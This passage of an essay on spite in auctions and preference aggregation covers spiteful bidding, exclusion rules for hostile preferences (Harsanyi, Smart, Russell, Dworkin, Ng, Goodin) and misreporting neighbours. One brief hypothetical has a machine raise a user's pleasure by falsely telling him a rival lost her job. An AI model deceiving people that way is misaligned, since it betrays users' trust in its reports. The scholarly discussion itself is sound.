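If Alice expects Bob to bid 9, she could retaliate by bidding 8, so that he wins and pays 8 for an hour worth 6 to him. She gives up a profit of 1 to make him lose 2. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* predicts both kinds of behaviour when bidders know each other's values, and reports experimental results broadly consistent with this.

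Spite gives Alice a reason to misreport under VCG in the three-option example too. If she reports that A is worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.6, B still wins, by 0.8 to 0.75, and she still pays 0.2, but Bob's payment rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

Companies have accused each other of bidding this way. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G radio frequencies, in which the Cellcom group had to pay 30 per cent more than a rival for an inferior bundle. Its chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Such bidding needn't involve ill will, because companies that compete for the same customers can have commercial reasons to raise a rival's costs.

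### How much spiteful bidders overbid

Bob usually won't know Alice's bid, so if he bids more than 6, he may win and pay more than the hour is worth to him. To work out how much he should overbid, suppose each bidder puts a weight of 1 − α on their own profit and −α on the other's. Here α measures spite, not envy. This equals a caring coefficient of −α/(1 − α), so an α of 1/3 corresponds to −0.5. Suppose also that each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that only they know it.

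Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, found the bidding rule from which neither bidder would want to depart if the other followed it. In this notation it is

b(v) = (v + α)/(1 + α)

To derive it, suppose both people follow the same rising rule b(v), and Bob considers raising his bid by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- With probability 1 − v, Alice values the hour more than he does and wins. She pays ε more, which gives Bob an expected gain of α(1 − v)ε.
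- With probability ε/b′(v), where b′(v) is the slope of the rule, Alice's bid falls in the tiny gap and Bob wins instead of her. Her value is then almost the same as his, so he takes over a profit of v − b that she would have had. His utility changes by (1 − α)(v − b) + α(v − b), or v − b, which is a loss when b is above v.

At his best bid the two effects cancel, so

b − v = α(1 − v) b′(v)

If the rule is a straight line, b = p + qv, this equation requires q = 1/(1 + α) and p = α/(1 + α), which gives the formula above. In the equation's other solutions, the bids grow without limit as v approaches 1.

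If values run from 0 to 10 and α is 1/3, Bob bids 7 for an hour worth 6 to him. Alice values the hour at 10, the maximum, and bids exactly 10, because there is no one with a higher value whose price she could raise. People with low values overbid most, since they are the most likely to lose. Someone who values the hour at 2 bids 4. A rival who values it at 3 bids 4.75, wins, and pays 4 for an hour worth 3.

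When both people are equally spiteful, the hour still goes to whoever values it more, and spite only raises the price. Spite raises the price less in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. People who are indifferent to each other bid half their value v, and spiteful people bid v/(2 − α). The table gives the average price of the hour, calculated from Morgan and colleagues' formulas.

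| α | Caring coefficient | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/3 | −0.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 4.44 | 5.56 |
| 1 | Only the other's loss matters | 6.67 | 6.67 |

*Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007) likewise found that the second-price auction earns the seller more than the first-price auction unless the bidders are entirely self-interested or entirely malicious. That extra revenue comes out of the bidders' profit, which is a drawback for a machine meant to serve them. The hour is worth 6.67 to the winner on average, and in the second-price auction, spite with an α of 1/3 halves the bidders' combined profit from 3.33 to 1.67. The first-price auction leaves them 2.67, but it isn't strategyproof even without spite, because everyone has to guess how far below their value to bid.

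Adding bidders doesn't eliminate spiteful bidding. Brandt and colleagues found that spiteful people in a second-price auction follow the same bidding rule however many take part. Morgan and colleagues show that in an open auction with rising bids, people can drop out at their true value until only two remain, because someone who leaves earlier doesn't set the price, but the last two still bid as spitefully as before.

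If one person is more spiteful than the other, the item can go to the person who values it less, as Sharma and Sandholm (2010) show in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*. Suppose the hour is worth 7 to Alice, who is indifferent to Bob and bids honestly, and 6 to Bob, who has a coefficient of −0.5. Bob's best bid is 7.33, so he wins the hour and pays 7 for it. Sharma and Sandholm also conclude that very unequal spite can make the first-price auction earn more, but their example is doubtful because the more spiteful person bids as much as 0.90 against someone who never bids above about 0.50, and could win just as surely by bidding slightly over 0.50.

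### Overbidding in the laboratory

People overbid in second-price auctions partly out of spite. Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, had pairs of students bid for 24 rounds, with values drawn at random from 1 to 100. On average, the students bid 5.1 points, or about 10 per cent, above their values. Other students faced a computer that replayed the bids of earlier human players, so their bids could not hurt anyone, and they overbid by only 1.9 points. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, and others may misunderstand the rules.

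Spite could explain the remaining 3.2 points. In the formula above, the average overbid on this scale is 100α/(2(1 + α)), so 3.2 points would require an α of about 0.07 and a caring coefficient of about −0.07. This rough estimate treats everyone as equally spiteful. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* reports an auction study whose co-author, Kimbrough, found that people "either go all out or they don't act spiteful at all." The low average could therefore come from a few very spiteful bidders.

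First-price auctions are less informative about spite. Morgan and colleagues note that in two-bidder experiments by Holt and Sherman, people bid about two-thirds of their value, which the spite formula predicts when α is 1/2. But people who dislike risk would also bid more, to reduce the chance of losing, and Morgan and colleagues prove that a common model of risk aversion fits such bids equally well.

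### When Bob minds who gets the hour

In these examples, Bob resents Alice's profit, so a higher price for her pleases him. He might instead resent her having the assistant at all, whatever she pays. VCG can handle this, because he can report the resentment as part of his value for each outcome. Suppose he values her getting the hour at −2. The total if she gets it is then 10 − 2 = 8, which still beats the 6 he would get from having it himself. Both people do best by reporting honestly, but Alice must pay 8, which is the 6 Bob loses by not getting the hour plus an extra 2 for his resentment.

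VCG can also make spiteful people pay. Suppose Alice values the hour at 10, and Bob has no use for it but is bothered by 12 if she gets it. The machine gives the hour to nobody and charges Bob 10 for Alice's loss. If twelve people are each bothered by 1 instead, the total is still −2 if she gets the hour, so the machine again withholds it. But nobody pays, because without any one of them, the other eleven would still have blocked her. The payments therefore deter one person's strong hostility much better than many people's mild dislike.

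A seller can exploit such feelings. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, showed that when a sale harms the people who don't get the item, the seller can collect money from people who receive nothing, and may earn most by not selling at all. Suppose an item is worth 5 to each of two rivals, and each would lose 20 if the other had it. The seller can offer to keep the item if both pay just under 20, and threaten to give it to one rival if the other refuses. Both would pay, so the seller would earn almost 40 and keep the item. Selling it to one of them could bring in at most 25, its value of 5 plus the loss of 20 that the buyer avoids.

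Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, derive the auction that earns the seller the most when bidders are spiteful or altruistic. In this auction, too, bidders pay even when the seller keeps the item, though the seller sometimes subsidises the losers. Both designs account for hostility but aim to maximise the seller's revenue. A machine that used them on its principals would make money from their fear or dislike of each other. Bartling and Netzer add that tailoring an auction like this requires detailed knowledge of how the bidders affect one another, which a designer will often lack.

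### Prices that a rival can't change

A simpler repair is to stop losing bids from affecting the winner's price. Suppose we require that honesty is best whatever the values turn out to be, that nobody loses by taking part, and that nobody can harm others without losing something themselves. Aradhye and colleagues prove that the machine must then offer the item to people one at a time, in a fixed order and at fixed prices, until someone accepts. It could offer the hour to Alice for 7 and, if she declines, to Bob for 4. If the hour is worth 10 to her and 6 to him, she pays 7 whatever he says.

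The rule that gives this protection is neither fair nor efficient. Alice comes first for no good reason, and she gets the hour even if it is worth 8 to her and 9 to Bob. Aradhye and colleagues show that if a rule with this protection must also treat everyone alike, or must never pass over a higher bidder for a lower one, it can never give the item to anyone.

The theorem also covers only people who harm others only when it costs them nothing. If the hour is worth 6.90 to Alice, she could buy it for 7 just to stop Bob from getting it for 4. She would lose 0.10 and deprive him of a profit of 2, which is worthwhile if her coefficient is below −0.05.

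Bartling and Netzer avoid these restrictions by paying bonuses and by making honesty best on average instead of in every case. In their auction, the winner pays their own bid, and everyone receives a bonus that depends only on their own bid. With two people and values spread evenly from 0 to 10, the bonus for a bid of b is b²/20. If both bid honestly, Alice pays 10 for an hour worth 10 and receives a bonus of 5, while Bob bids 6 and receives 1.80. If Bob raised his bid to 9, his expected profit would fall to 1.35 and Alice's profit would still be 5. Even outbidding her wouldn't reduce her profit, because she was going to pay the hour's full value.

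If Bob's spite concerns only Alice's profit, it therefore gives him no reason to lie, however strong it is. If he resents her having the hour at all, he may still overbid. In the laboratory, students in this auction bid an average of 0.4 points below their values, which is statistically indistinguishable from honest bidding. The item went to the person who valued it most about 90 per cent of the time, much as in the second-price auction.

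The auction has other drawbacks. Honesty is a bidder's best strategy only if the others are honest too. To set the bonuses, the designer must know how people's values are distributed, and with some distributions the bonuses can exceed the winner's payment. Individual bids were also more scattered than in the second-price auction, perhaps because students had to guess what others would do.

Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, apply the same idea to other problems. They call a mechanism externality-free if nobody's report can change the payoff of someone who reports honestly. They assume that people look after their own interests when they can't affect anyone else's. So if honesty is best for a self-interested person in an externality-free mechanism, it is also best for someone who is spiteful, envious or kind.

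They tested this with pairs of students who played a buyer and a seller. In a conventional mechanism, buyers who valued the goods highly could understate their value at a cost of 2 cents to themselves, which cost the seller €1.13 or €0.34 depending on the seller's production costs. Eight of 63 buyers did so in the first case and 10 of 63 in the second. In the externality-free version, where understating didn't affect the seller, the numbers fell to 1 and 2 of 64. The first comparison is cleaner because lying still cost the buyer 2 cents in the externality-free version. In the second, the cost rose to 19 cents, which alone could have deterred some buyers. The sellers were earning more than the buyers, so the buyers who lied may have been envious rather than spiteful.

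This protection didn't raise profits. Sellers earned €4.77 on average in the externality-free version and €4.82 in the conventional one, a difference that could be due to chance. Bierbrauer and colleagues calculate that more than 38 per cent of buyers would have to misreport for the externality-free version to be more profitable, and only about 14 per cent did. A third version removed only the buyers' influence on the sellers, where most of the lying had occurred. It performed significantly better than the conventional mechanism, but to build it, a designer has to know in advance which lies to expect.

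### Payments in assistance games

The December 2020 paper on multi-principal assistance games sets money transfers aside. In discussing votes that people pay for, Fickinger and colleagues also note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when wealth is unequal. If Alice is richer and a dollar matters half as much to her as to Bob, her bid of 10 beats his bid of 6 even though it represents less well-being. She also gives up less well-being for each dollar she spends on harming him than he would if he spent it on harming her.

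Limiting people's influence on one another doesn't require money. A machine could give each principal five hours of its time to use as they like. Nobody could then change anyone else's allocation by lying, so even a spiteful person would have no reason to try. But an hour that Bob doesn't need couldn't go to Alice, and the rule wouldn't stop her from using her own hours to make his life worse. In collegial work, by contrast, lying naturally means giving something up, but how much the liar gives up doesn't depend on how much the lie harms others.

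Payments could also be used in training language models, for example by deducting them from the wages of the people who compare answers. In the two-labeller example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the first labeller pretended to dislike the second feature, the only one the other labeller cared about. This switched the choice from answer a to answer b and gained her 0.25. Under VCG, if rewards are measured in money, she would have to pay what answer a is worth to the other labeller, 0.5, so she would do better to be honest.

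The first labeller could still hurt the second with a smaller lie. If everyone is honest, the method chooses answer a and the second labeller pays 0.25. If the first labeller instead claims to dislike the second feature 0.4 times as much as she likes the first, answer a still wins and she still pays nothing, but the second labeller's payment rises to 0.45, leaving the second labeller with 0.05 instead of 0.25. The developer would also have to find out how much money each answer is worth to each labeller, which choices between pairs of answers don't show.

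## Should the machine ignore hostile preferences?

Payments can get a hostile person to report their preferences honestly, or make harm expensive, but the machine still counts honestly reported spite in the total. A designer could instead adopt an exclusion rule, which gives hostile preferences no weight when the machine combines people's utilities. The best-known argument for such a rule comes from Harsanyi, whose theorem is also the usual reason for adding up utilities. As before, worked examples without a named source follow from the definitions and are not published results.

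### Harsanyi's argument

In the 1977 essay that states the theorem, Harsanyi says that social utility, the total we ought to maximise, must leave out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". The argument has three premises, the last of which Harsanyi relies on without stating:

1. Our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. No amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help that person hurt someone else out of sheer malice.
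3. Social utility should include only those preferences that other people could have an obligation to help satisfy.

Harsanyi concludes that malicious preferences don't belong in social utility. He adds that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Social utility would count Bob's need for food as much as anyone's and exclude only his wish to see Alice go hungry.

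The weak point is the move from the second premise to the third. Someone who wants to count every preference can agree that I needn't help Bob hurt Alice, and say this is because my goodwill towards her outweighs my goodwill towards him. If two people are thirsty and I have one glass of water, I needn't give it to the less thirsty one, but that person's thirst still counts for something. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that malice gives other people no reason to act at all.

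Harsanyi comes closer to this claim in another passage, which the political theorist Robert Goodin quotes in *Laundering preferences* (1986). Harsanyi writes that human sympathy can hardly require us to help sadists cause unnecessary suffering, even if a very large number of them would get very high utility from it. If he is right, increasing the number of sadists never creates a duty to help them. This would protect an unpopular person when many people's mild dislikes could otherwise tip the sum of utilities against them.

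Harsanyi's exclusion of hostile preferences is in tension with another principle in his essay, preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. He allows one correction, which is to count only a person's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This correction would remove some hostile preferences without any special rule. If Bob hates Alice because of a false rumour, his true preferences don't include harming her. But if he would still want her to suffer under those conditions, preference autonomy implies that her suffering is good for him, and Harsanyi still excludes his preference for it.

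The two principles are consistent if autonomy determines what is good for Bob and the exclusion determines what others owe him. But the machine then no longer maximises the sum of what is good for each person. Ignoring Bob's spite can't be justified as being for his own good, and Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities with the hostile preferences removed only if the Pareto axiom applies to those utilities instead of the originals. Someone also has to decide which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi mentions a German philosopher, Leonard Nelson, who held that we must respect only "legitimate" interests, and regrets that Nelson never gave a clear test for legitimacy, but Harsanyi doesn't give one either.

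### Smart's deluded sadist

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he imagines a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and is delighted by the thought. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary torments, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

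Most people still find the sadist repugnant. Smart compares this to a distaste for cheese in someone who got an electric shock whenever they tasted it as a child. In our world sadists invariably do harm, so we have learned to dislike their pleasure as well as the harm. Smart argues that once we allow for this, it isn't absurd to hold that no pleasure is bad in itself.

The example is about pleasure, but Harsanyi is writing about preferences, and a machine would treat the two differently. If Bob's utility is the pleasure he feels, the machine could raise it, without harming Alice, by telling him falsely that she has lost her job. Smart could object to the side effects of having a machine that lies, but not to Bob's enjoyment. In Russell's model, Bob's utility depends on how Alice is really doing, so only a real misfortune would raise it.

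Smart doesn't think the disagreement matters much in practice, because there are always enough other reasons to oppose sadism. That may be true when a person is deciding whether to stop a torturer, but it is less convincing for a machine that adds up many small quantities. When three colleagues slightly dislike Alice, the machine gives her less help, and there may be no outrage or visible injury to serve as another reason to oppose this.

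Some people object to counting such pleasures even when they could never change the decision. In *Evil pleasure*, the philosopher Iain Law illustrates the objection with a rape by several attackers. The victim's suffering always outweighs the attackers' pleasure, but each additional attacker makes the total slightly less bad, even though the crime seems worse with more attackers. An exclusion rule removes this problem completely, while giving the victim's suffering more weight does not.

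### Russell's cautious thumb

In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes Harsanyi's second premise with approval and says designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against people who enjoy others' suffering. He is much less sure about envy and pride. He considers giving them little or no weight, but worries about the consequences because they are so common. Positional goods are everywhere in modern life, and some psychologists think people's self-esteem depends partly on their standing in a group and their group's standing among others. He writes that envy and pride might be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others.

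In his slides from the same year, Russell expresses no such hesitation. Under the heading "Nasty", he proposes to "zero out" negative-altruism preferences and lists sadism, pride and envy together. Slides leave little room for caveats, so he may not have changed his mind. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article in Science Focus, he leaves open whether machines should simply ignore such preferences.

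"Zero out" can also mean several things. Alice, from the earlier example, cares a little about Bob (0.2) but is envious (0.5) and proud (0.3), so her utility is 1.8w_A − 0.6w_B. Bob is indifferent to her, and the machine divides ten units between them, with each person's well-being equal to the logarithm of their share.

| What the machine does with Alice's utility | Alice's units | Bob's units |
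|---|---|---|
| Counts all of it | 8.18 | 1.82 |
| Sets her weight of −0.6 on Bob to zero and changes nothing else | 6.43 | 3.57 |
| Removes her envy and pride, leaving w_A + 0.2w_B | 4.55 | 5.45 |

In the second row, Alice still benefits from caring about status, because her envy and pride also raised the weight on her own well-being. The third row avoids this by removing those motives, but the machine would have to know how much of her attitude is envy and how much is care. It can't infer this from her choices about Bob. If it saw only those choices, it would take her for a spiteful person with a coefficient of −1/3, set that to zero and give each of them five units.

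A cautious designer might shrink hostile preferences instead of deleting them. Chang points out in a footnote that this doesn't rule out persecution, because enough haters would still outweigh their victim. If the machine counts hostility at half strength, it takes twenty people with a coefficient of −0.1, instead of ten, to bring Alice's weight to zero. At a tenth of its strength it takes a hundred, which would be adequate protection in an office but not in a city.

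Russell hopes that people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines may become more altruistic and less driven by pride and envy. Hare, Kaplow and Shavell similarly say that laws may weaken the hostile wishes they frustrate. Chang replies that this can't be the main reason to refuse such wishes, because we would still want to refuse them even if we knew they would never change.

### Leaving out kindness too

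Some writers, including Dworkin, would exclude every preference about other people, even the kind ones. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises the distinction he uses. A personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, partly because of the complaint about double counting. His other reason is that a Nazi who thinks some people's preferences should count for less is denying the principle of equal weight that the sum relies on, so the sum can't be neutral about his view.

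Chang thinks this second argument excludes both too much and too little. It would apply to anybody whose political views differ from utilitarianism, including people who want more equality than utilitarianism requires. But it would not apply to people who favour their own relatives or ethnic group out of simple fondness, without any theory about whose preferences count. Harsanyi's original rule kept such fondness, but in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988) he came to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, including altruistic ones.

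The economist Yew-Kwang Ng reaches a similar rule with a different argument. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999) gives an example with two people. The first cares only about their own welfare, while the second has a utility equal to their own welfare plus half of the first person's welfare.

| Option | Welfare of first and second person | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
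| x | 2 and 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 and 2 | 8 | 11 |

Adding up utilities favours y, but adding up welfare favours x. Ng argues for x, because total utility counts the first person's welfare one and a half times and the second person's only once. He compares this to laws against neglecting children, which he says should make a child's welfare count as much as the parents', but not more.

But Ng does not want to ignore everything people feel about each other. If a mother grieves for her child, her grief is part of her own welfare and counts in full. Suppose one of two people must die, and one has no close friends while the other has many loving relatives. Most people would hope the second survives, because the second person's death would cause more suffering, and Ng thinks they are right. He does exclude concern that goes beyond one's own feelings. To show that such concern exists, he imagines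 a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. One sends you to perfect bliss and everyone else to hell. The other gives you very slightly less bliss and everyone else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt can't spoil your enjoyment, yet most people would press the second button.

The same distinction applies to malice. If Bob feels miserable whenever Alice does well, his misery is part of his welfare in Ng's sense, so the machine must count it, but it is not part of his intrinsic well-being in Russell's sense. Suppose Bob has a coefficient of −0.5, of which −0.3 is misery he feels and −0.2 is a wish that doesn't affect his mood. Ng's rule drops only the wish, so Alice's weight is 0.7 and she gets 4.12 of the ten units, compared with 3.33 if both parts count and 5 if neither does. Ng accepts that a society may have to disregard even genuine feelings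 of this kind because of practical difficulties and bad side effects, but he sets those aside in the paper.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, separates welfare preferences from "all-things-considered preferences", which include moral and social views. What people tell developers may not match either kind. For instance, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still think on reflection that it shouldn't. Counting only welfare preferences would exclude spite, as Dworkin's rule does. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors would rather AI systems followed standards that the people affected could agree on. Under such standards, an assistant might try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse to do the harm itself.

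*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects preference aggregation more broadly. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse. On this view, excluding spite from the aggregate would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Reasons a hostile person could accept

Harsanyi's argument gives Bob little reason to agree that his spite shouldn't count. Goodin suggests four reasons that people could find in their own preferences. A person's choices may misrepresent what they want, because they lacked information or didn't think. They may wish they didn't have the preference, as someone ashamed of their jealousy does. They may be willing to give up interfering with others if others stop interfering with them. Or the preference may depend on something that satisfying it would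 destroy.

The earlier vote over Carol's plan shows how the third reason works. Carol lost 5 units from the cut, and Alice and Bob each gained 0.5 in pleasure. If each of the three is the victim once, each loses 5 and gains 0.5 twice, so all of them do better by agreeing in advance that such pleasures won't count. But Alice has no reason to agree if she is sure she will never be the victim, and members of a majority that has always been secure may feel just as sure.

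The fourth reason is the most ingenious but the least convincing. Goodin argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity. If public policy took away that dignity, the sadist would lose the satisfaction, so the sadist's own wishes imply that policy should protect the victim. This could be true of someone who enjoys humiliation, but it isn't true of the people in the money-burning experiments, who destroyed the earnings of partners they couldn't identify, or of a neighbour who simply wants Alice to be poor.

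Goodin also separates two ways to deal with hostile preferences. An "input filter" refuses to count them. An "output filter", such as a legal right, counts them but forbids certain results. He prefers input filters, because a state that adds up its citizens' contempt for somebody has already insulted that person, whatever it then does. In a footnote he adds a practical reason, which is that hostile preferences still influence the choice among the results an output filter allows. For example, if the machine guarantees Alice at least three of the ten units, Bob's spite still reduces her share from 5 to 3.33, and the guarantee has no effect.

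### How the exclusion rules divide things

Suppose the machine divides 30 units among Alice, Bob and Carol, with each person's well-being again equal to the logarithm of their share. Bob and Carol care about Alice, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Alice and Bob dislike Carol, each with a coefficient of −0.3. Nobody has feelings about Bob. The weight on each person's well-being is 1 plus the others' coefficients toward that person that the rule counts.

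| What the machine counts | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.6 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Everything except hostility | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Feelings but not pure concern (Ng), if each is half of every coefficient | 14.1 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Only each person's own well-being | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Dropping only hostility more than doubles Carol's share, but Alice still gets twice as much as either of the others because people are fond of her. Being disliked no longer reduces a person's share, but being nobody's favourite still reduces it as much as before. In a workplace, a machine with this rule would be slower to help a new employee than someone with many friends. Harsanyi's later, stricter rule avoids this, but it also ignores what parents want for their children.

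Any of these exclusions can lead the machine to reject something that everyone prefers. The two enemies who each put a weight of −2 on the other's units both prefer (0, 0) to (5, 5), but a machine that drops hostility gives them 5 units each anyway. Few people would object to that. The stricter rule, which counts only each person's own well-being, also overrides kind wishes. Suppose Bob has a coefficient of 2 towards his baby daughter, who is indifferent to him. The machine gives them 5 units each, but both would prefer her to have 6.67 and him to have 3.33. An easy repair is to let Bob give her some of his units afterwards.

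Chang wants to keep the Pareto principle and suggests ranking it above fairness, so that fairness decides only between options on which people disagree. This gives a bad result for the two enemies. Suppose a machine first discarded every option that both would give up for another, then chose the option with the highest total well-being from the rest. It would reject (5, 5) and give all ten units to one of them. Choosing the winner by a coin toss wouldn't help, since each would expect a utility of −5 from the toss and both would rather have nothing.

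### Meddling and the liberal paradox

Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity can conflict with personal freedom even when nobody is spiteful. In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Bob, a prude, would prefer that nobody read it, but if someone must, he would rather read it himself than have Alice read it. Alice would like to read it, but she would like it even more if Bob had to, and she likes it least if nobody does.

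Suppose each person should decide what they read. If the choice is between Bob reading the book and nobody reading it, Bob decides, and nobody reads it. If the choice is between Alice reading it and nobody reading it, Alice decides, and she reads it. So Alice reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Bob reading it. But both of them would rather Bob read it than Alice. Ranking Bob reading it above Alice reading it completes a circle, so no option respects both their freedom and their shared preference.

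A rule that drops only hostility doesn't help, because Bob may wish Alice well and think the book will corrupt her. Dworkin's rule does give an answer, because the machine ignores what each wants the other to read. Alice wants to read the book and Bob doesn't, so she gets it. This protects their freedom by overriding a preference they share. The same happens when two people dislike each other's private habits more than they enjoy their own. If the machine ignores their disapproval, both keep their habits, although each would prefer that both stop.

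Chang's solution is to let people give up their rights. Bob could agree to read the book if Alice agreed not to. Both would gain from the bargain, but both would also be tempted to break it, and somebody would have to check that Bob actually read the book. A machine could do the checking, though a liberal might object to its doing so.

### Punishment, envy and competition

Harsanyi's list includes resentment, so it may cover a victim's wish for a thief to suffer. Suppose Bob would lose 3 units from a fine that prevents later thefts worth 2 to other people, and ten neighbours would each gain 0.2 from knowing that he got what he deserved. The machine imposes the fine if it counts the neighbours' satisfaction, because the benefits total 4, but not if it ignores their satisfaction, because the benefits are then only 2. If the fine is paid to Alice, his victim, she gains the 3 that he loses, and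 preventing the later thefts adds a net gain of 2. The machine then imposes the fine without counting anyone's wish to see him suffer.

The rule therefore matters most when punishment would benefit nobody. Even then, someone who believes in retribution needn't want the machine to count the neighbours' satisfaction, because if Bob deserves to suffer, he deserves it however many people are pleased. The political philosopher Brian Barry said that a utilitarian would be "rather eccentric" to factor Barry's judgement about social welfare into the utilitarian's own. A view about justice is something to agree or disagree with, but a machine that treats it as a taste doesn't consider whether it is right.

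*Envy as a complaint.* Suppose the machine wrongly believes that Bob needs little help and gives Alice eight of its ten available hours. Bob is annoyed whenever he sees it working for her. A designer who gives his envy no weight can still use it as evidence that the machine may have misjudged his needs. If he would be just as happy with more hours for himself as with fewer for her, he is probably asking for fair treatment.

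Evidence of need won't cover every case. In the earlier example where Bob cares about Alice, he gets 4 units to her 6 because he is kinder than she is, and ignoring hostile preferences doesn't change that. If a designer added a term for his resentment to Russell's model and then applied Harsanyi's list, the machine would discard the resentment as malice, even though his complaint is reasonable, and still give him 4 units.

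Suppose Alice and Bob both want the machine to arrange a chess match between them. Preparing takes 0.5 units of utility from each of them. The winner will gain 3 units from pride and the loser will lose 1 unit to envy. They are evenly matched, so each expects to gain 0.5 overall. If the machine ignores pride and envy, it counts only the loss from preparing and refuses. The same reasoning would rule out most sport. A more sensible rule would count the wish to win a contest that everybody involved has chosen to enter, but still ignore a runner's wish to trip a rival. But people don't choose to enter every contest, and neighbours may find themselves competing over cars without having agreed to it.

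Hostility can also influence a machine that gives it no weight. Suppose the machine must assign Alice to one of two teams and cares only about people's own well-being. Several members of the team whose work she prefers dislike her and would make her life unpleasant. The machine may then send her to the other team for her own good, and the hostile members get what they wanted. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which a white mother had lost custody of her child after marrying a black man. The Court ruled that the law could not, "directly or indirectly", give effect to private prejudice. A machine that followed the same principle would sometimes have to assign Alice to the team where it expected her to be worse off or, better, do something about her colleagues' hostility.

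### The neighbour who says he wants quiet

An exclusion rule gives hostile people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose Alice's shop is worth 6 units of utility to her, and its noise lowers her neighbour Bob's utility by 1. Bob also puts a weight of −0.5 on Alice's utility, so her loss of 6 would be worth 3 to him. If he tells the truth and the machine ignores his spite, it compares his gain of 1 with her loss of 6 and keeps the shop open. If he hides his spite and claims that the noise lowers his utility by 7, the machine closes the shop and he gains 4.

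Goodin observes that people in public political debate already tend to leave out their selfish reasons and give public-spirited ones. He proposes extending the rules of parliamentary courtesy so that nobody can defend a law with racist arguments in the chamber. He concedes that the same laws might still pass, that their sponsors' motives might be an open secret, and that the sponsors could boast about them outside. The rule would then be little more than a polite fiction, though he thinks it would still protect the self-respect of the people it concerned, which is a weaker benefit than keeping one's shop.

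The simplest way to test Bob is to offer him quiet without closing the shop. The machine could propose soundproofing, later deliveries or thicker windows. Someone who only wants quiet should accept whatever works, whereas Bob would get only 1 of the 4 units he was hoping for. The machine could also check whether he complained about the previous tenant, who was just as loud, or ask whether he would mind a similar shop with a different owner. It could measure the noise and ask the other neighbours about it.

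Bob may recognise these tests. He could accept the soundproofing and then complain about parking, and after that about the smell. Each complaint sounds reasonable on its own, but a series of them can be evidence of hostility. Suppose the machine starts out 20 per cent sure that he is hostile, and that after each repair a hostile neighbour would find a new objection four times in five, and an ordinary neighbour once in five. By Bayes' rule, each new complaint multiplies the odds of hostility by four. The machine's confidence rises to 50 per cent after the first, 80 per cent after the second and 94 per cent after the third. However, someone living beside a shop that really does cause noise, smells and parking problems would make the same complaints, so the machine should check whether they are justified before it draws conclusions about him.

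The machine could also require Bob to give up something worth 6 to him, the amount Alice would lose. He would refuse, because closing the shop gains him only 4. But this tests how strongly he feels, not why. If his coefficient were below −5/6, closing the shop would be worth more than 6 to him and he would accept, while a neighbour losing sleep to the noise might have too little to give up.

The lie has another drawback for Bob if the machine also works for him at home. Because he has told it that noise is seven times as bad for him as it really is, the machine should turn down his music, discourage his parties and vacuum while he is out. To be believed, he has to live as if he couldn't bear noise. Collegial mechanisms rely on the same kind of deterrent, but here it works only if the machine applies what it learns about Bob to every part of his life. Bob must also like noise enough to miss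 it, so a hostile neighbour with quiet habits could lie without losing anything.

Some motives will remain impossible to separate. Dworkin gives the example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may support the policy out of contempt, or only because it improves his own chances. A rule against external preferences would exclude the first motive but count the second, so every contemptuous applicant can claim to be merely ambitious. Dworkin therefore relies on rights, which rule out the kinds of decision that contempt is likely to have influenced, whatever reasons people give. Goodin prefers input filters but accepts output filters as a second line of defence. In Alice's case, an output filter could forbid the machine to close a shop because of one neighbour's complaint, however strong the complaint seems. Bob would still be entitled to the soundproofing,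 because the noise lowers his utility by 1 whether or not he hates her.
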